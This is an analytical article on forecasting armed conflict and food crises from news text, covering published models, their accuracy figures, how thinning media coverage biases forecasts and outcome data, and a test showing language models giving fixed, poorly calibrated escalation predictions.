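The project now publishes monthly forecasts for more than 170 countries, looking 3 and 12 months ahead. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes both a text-only forecast, published in the first week of the month, and a combined forecast, published once data on deaths arrive around the 20th. Neither is designed to predict one country invading another.

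The forecasts were for armed conflict, defined as at least 0.5 deaths a month per million people, over the following year. With a threshold that catches half of all outbreaks, more than 80 percent of the combined model's warnings were right. For countries with more than five years of peace, a threshold that catches 20 percent of outbreaks gave warnings that were right only about 20 percent of the time, though this is several times better than chance.

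The text-only model correctly classified 82 percent of escalations in the number of deaths, compared with 71 percent for the combined model, but only 52 percent of the cases where nothing changed, compared with 87 percent. Mueller and colleagues take the higher figure for escalations as a sign that text can identify coming changes. But if most of the errors in the no-change cases were predictions of escalation, only about one in ten of the text-only model's escalation warnings was right, compared with one in four for the combined model. A model that warns this often will catch most escalations even if it has little skill.

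These figures come from forecasts that the researchers reconstructed for past dates. In July 2024 the Oslo peace research institute PRIO began a stricter test, scoring forecasts of conflict deaths in months that had not yet happened. Teams from 13 institutions took part. As of February 2025, the organisers' own benchmark, Conflictology, led for both countries and smaller areas. It simply treats each place's recent death tolls as the range of likely outcomes.

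That ranking was provisional, and it doesn't isolate the contribution of text. It fits the finding that past violence is a very hard predictor to beat where fighting is under way. It is much less informative about the first outbreak in a peaceful country, because the challenge scored forecasts of the number of deaths, and most deaths occur in ongoing wars.

### Picking words that precede hunger

Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2023), in *Predicting food crises using news streams*, forecast food insecurity by district. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, FEWS NET, assigns each district a phase from 1 (minimal) to 5 (famine), three or four times a year. The researchers collected 11.2 million English-language articles, published between 1980 and 2020, about 37 countries that FEWS NET covers. They then chose their search terms in four steps:

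1. They started with 13 phrases such as "famine" and "food insecurity", and used a program that analyses sentence structure to find the causes that articles linked to them. From a sentence about a county at risk of famine after floods and pests had ravaged its crops, the program took "floods" and "pests". This produced 1,062 terms, and 93 books and studies on food insecurity added another 149.
2. They added 738 terms with similar meanings, such as "terrorist" alongside "terrorism".
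3. For each term and district, they calculated the share of the month's articles mentioning the district that also mentioned the term.
4. They kept a term only if its past values helped predict a district's phase beyond the phase's own past values. Of 1,949 terms, 167 passed at the 1 percent level, when about 19 useless ones would be expected to pass by chance.

The last step used data only up to July 2010, before any of the test periods.

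The main test forecast the phase three months ahead in 1,162 districts across 21 countries. The "traditional" model used conflict deaths, food prices, rainfall, evaporation, vegetation and fixed features such as population. Like the news models, it also used past phases, which made it a reasonably strong benchmark. An outbreak is a rise to phase 3 or above that lasts at least two periods.

| Forecast | Root mean squared error | Outbreaks caught | Precision |
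|---|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET experts | 0.189 | 51% | 71% |
| Traditional model | 0.149 | 62% | 80% |
| News model | 0.099 | 77% | 80% |
| Traditional and news | 0.082 | 91% | 80% |

Adding news text to the traditional model cut its error by 45 percent, a far larger reduction than news text has produced in GDP forecasts against a comparable benchmark. The news text also improved forecasts up to 12 months ahead.

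Part of the reason is that the traditional data miss some events or record them late. In 2011 the Jamaame district of Somalia went from phase 2 to phase 4. The share of articles about Jamaame that mentioned conflict began rising five months earlier, but the conflict data recorded no deaths there until the summer of 2012. In Yambio, South Sudan, news about pests peaked in September 2016 during an armyworm infestation, four months before the vegetation index showed a change and five months before the phase rose. An example from Ethiopia is less convincing because the phase rose in July 2010, within the period Balashankar and colleagues used to choose their terms.

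The outbreak results call for more caution than the forecast errors. The rule predicts an outbreak only when the forecast is high for two periods in a row. As the equations are written, the second forecast uses the actual phase from the first period, when the crisis has already begun, so the warning would come too late to be a three-month warning. The researchers also used the test results to find the thresholds that give 80 percent precision, which a live forecaster couldn't do. Both problems affect all three models, so their ranking is more reliable than the 91 percent figure.

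News may also have an advantage because FEWS NET's phases are expert judgements. If the experts read the same reports of floods and fighting, the news model may partly predict their decisions. A stronger benchmark would also add more timely data. *On the forecastability of food insecurity* (Foini, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2023), for example, used near real-time World Food Programme data on food consumption.

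### Coverage that thins as danger rises

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) divided the number of English-language articles about conflict by the number of recorded conflict events in 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. Israel had 63.9 articles per event, Ukraine 4.2, South Sudan 1.0 and Myanmar 0.29. The events include protests as well as violence, so the figures don't measure only attention to war, but this doesn't explain a gap of about 220 to 1 between Israel and Myanmar.

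Thin coverage makes an index noisy, and Balashankar and colleagues found that their news forecasts were substantially more accurate where coverage was heavier.

Coverage can also collapse because danger is rising, as reporters leave or a government shuts newspapers down. The public conflict forecasts reduce noise by giving months with more words more weight. For a topic with share $x_t$ in a month with $w_t$ words, the smoothed value is

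$$X_T = \frac{\sum_{t \le T} 0.8^{\,T-t}\, w_t\, x_t}{\sum_{t \le T} 0.8^{\,T-t}\, w_t}$$

Suppose newspapers print 10,000 words about a country in one month, 10 percent of them on terrorism, and terrorism's share rises to 60 percent the next month. If newspapers still print 10,000 words, the smoothed value rises to 38 percent. If most reporters have left and only 500 words appear, it rises to just 13 percent. The weighting that reduces noise also makes the index respond less to a growing threat when coverage falls.

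The models also use the amount of text as a predictor, which gives them some protection when news coverage suddenly drops. In Mueller and Rauh's test, the amount of text was among the most important predictors after past violence and terrorism news. A random forest can therefore learn to associate such a drop with higher risk if its training data include enough examples.

Balashankar and colleagues simulated the loss of newspapers. When they removed the largest source, which supplied 18 percent of the articles, the combined model's error rose by 16 percent. When they removed the ten largest, the error rose by 39 percent but stayed below the traditional model's. These results are reassuring about the loss of a supplier but less so about war, because the simulation removed the same sources in every district. A harder test would remove articles only from districts where the phase is about to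 rise.

Missing coverage affects the recorded outcomes too. Mittermaier (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, notes that conflict data come mostly from news reports. Suppose reporters cover only six of ten outbreaks. If a model predicts five of those six and none of the others, its measured recall is 83 percent, but its true recall is 50 percent. Where nobody reports the violence, a forecast of peace counts as correct, and the model learns to treat a lack of coverage as a sign of peace. Mueller and colleagues say that censored media caused no obvious failure in forecasting outbreaks after long peace, but they tested their forecasts against recorded deaths, which leave out any outbreak that nobody recorded. Missing coverage affects food insecurity data less, since FEWS NET also uses evidence such as people's diets and body mass.

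Nemkova gave two language models only a country's name and a period, and asked whether deaths would rise by more than 30 percent. Overall, the models did worse than a simple equation using recent deaths. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the least covered countries. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in 120 cases from the most covered countries, so it missed all five that occurred there.

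The comparison is unfair to the models, because only the equation had current data. But adding three months of event counts to the prompt made most of the models' results worse. The models' fixed answers also suggest a risk in using the models to score articles, since a report from South Sudan might get a high score just because of the country's name. Researchers can check for this by swapping the country names in a few hundred articles and seeing whether the scores change.

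For places with very little news coverage, the safest practice is to publish the article count beside each forecast and mark the risk as unknown when the count falls below a preset minimum.
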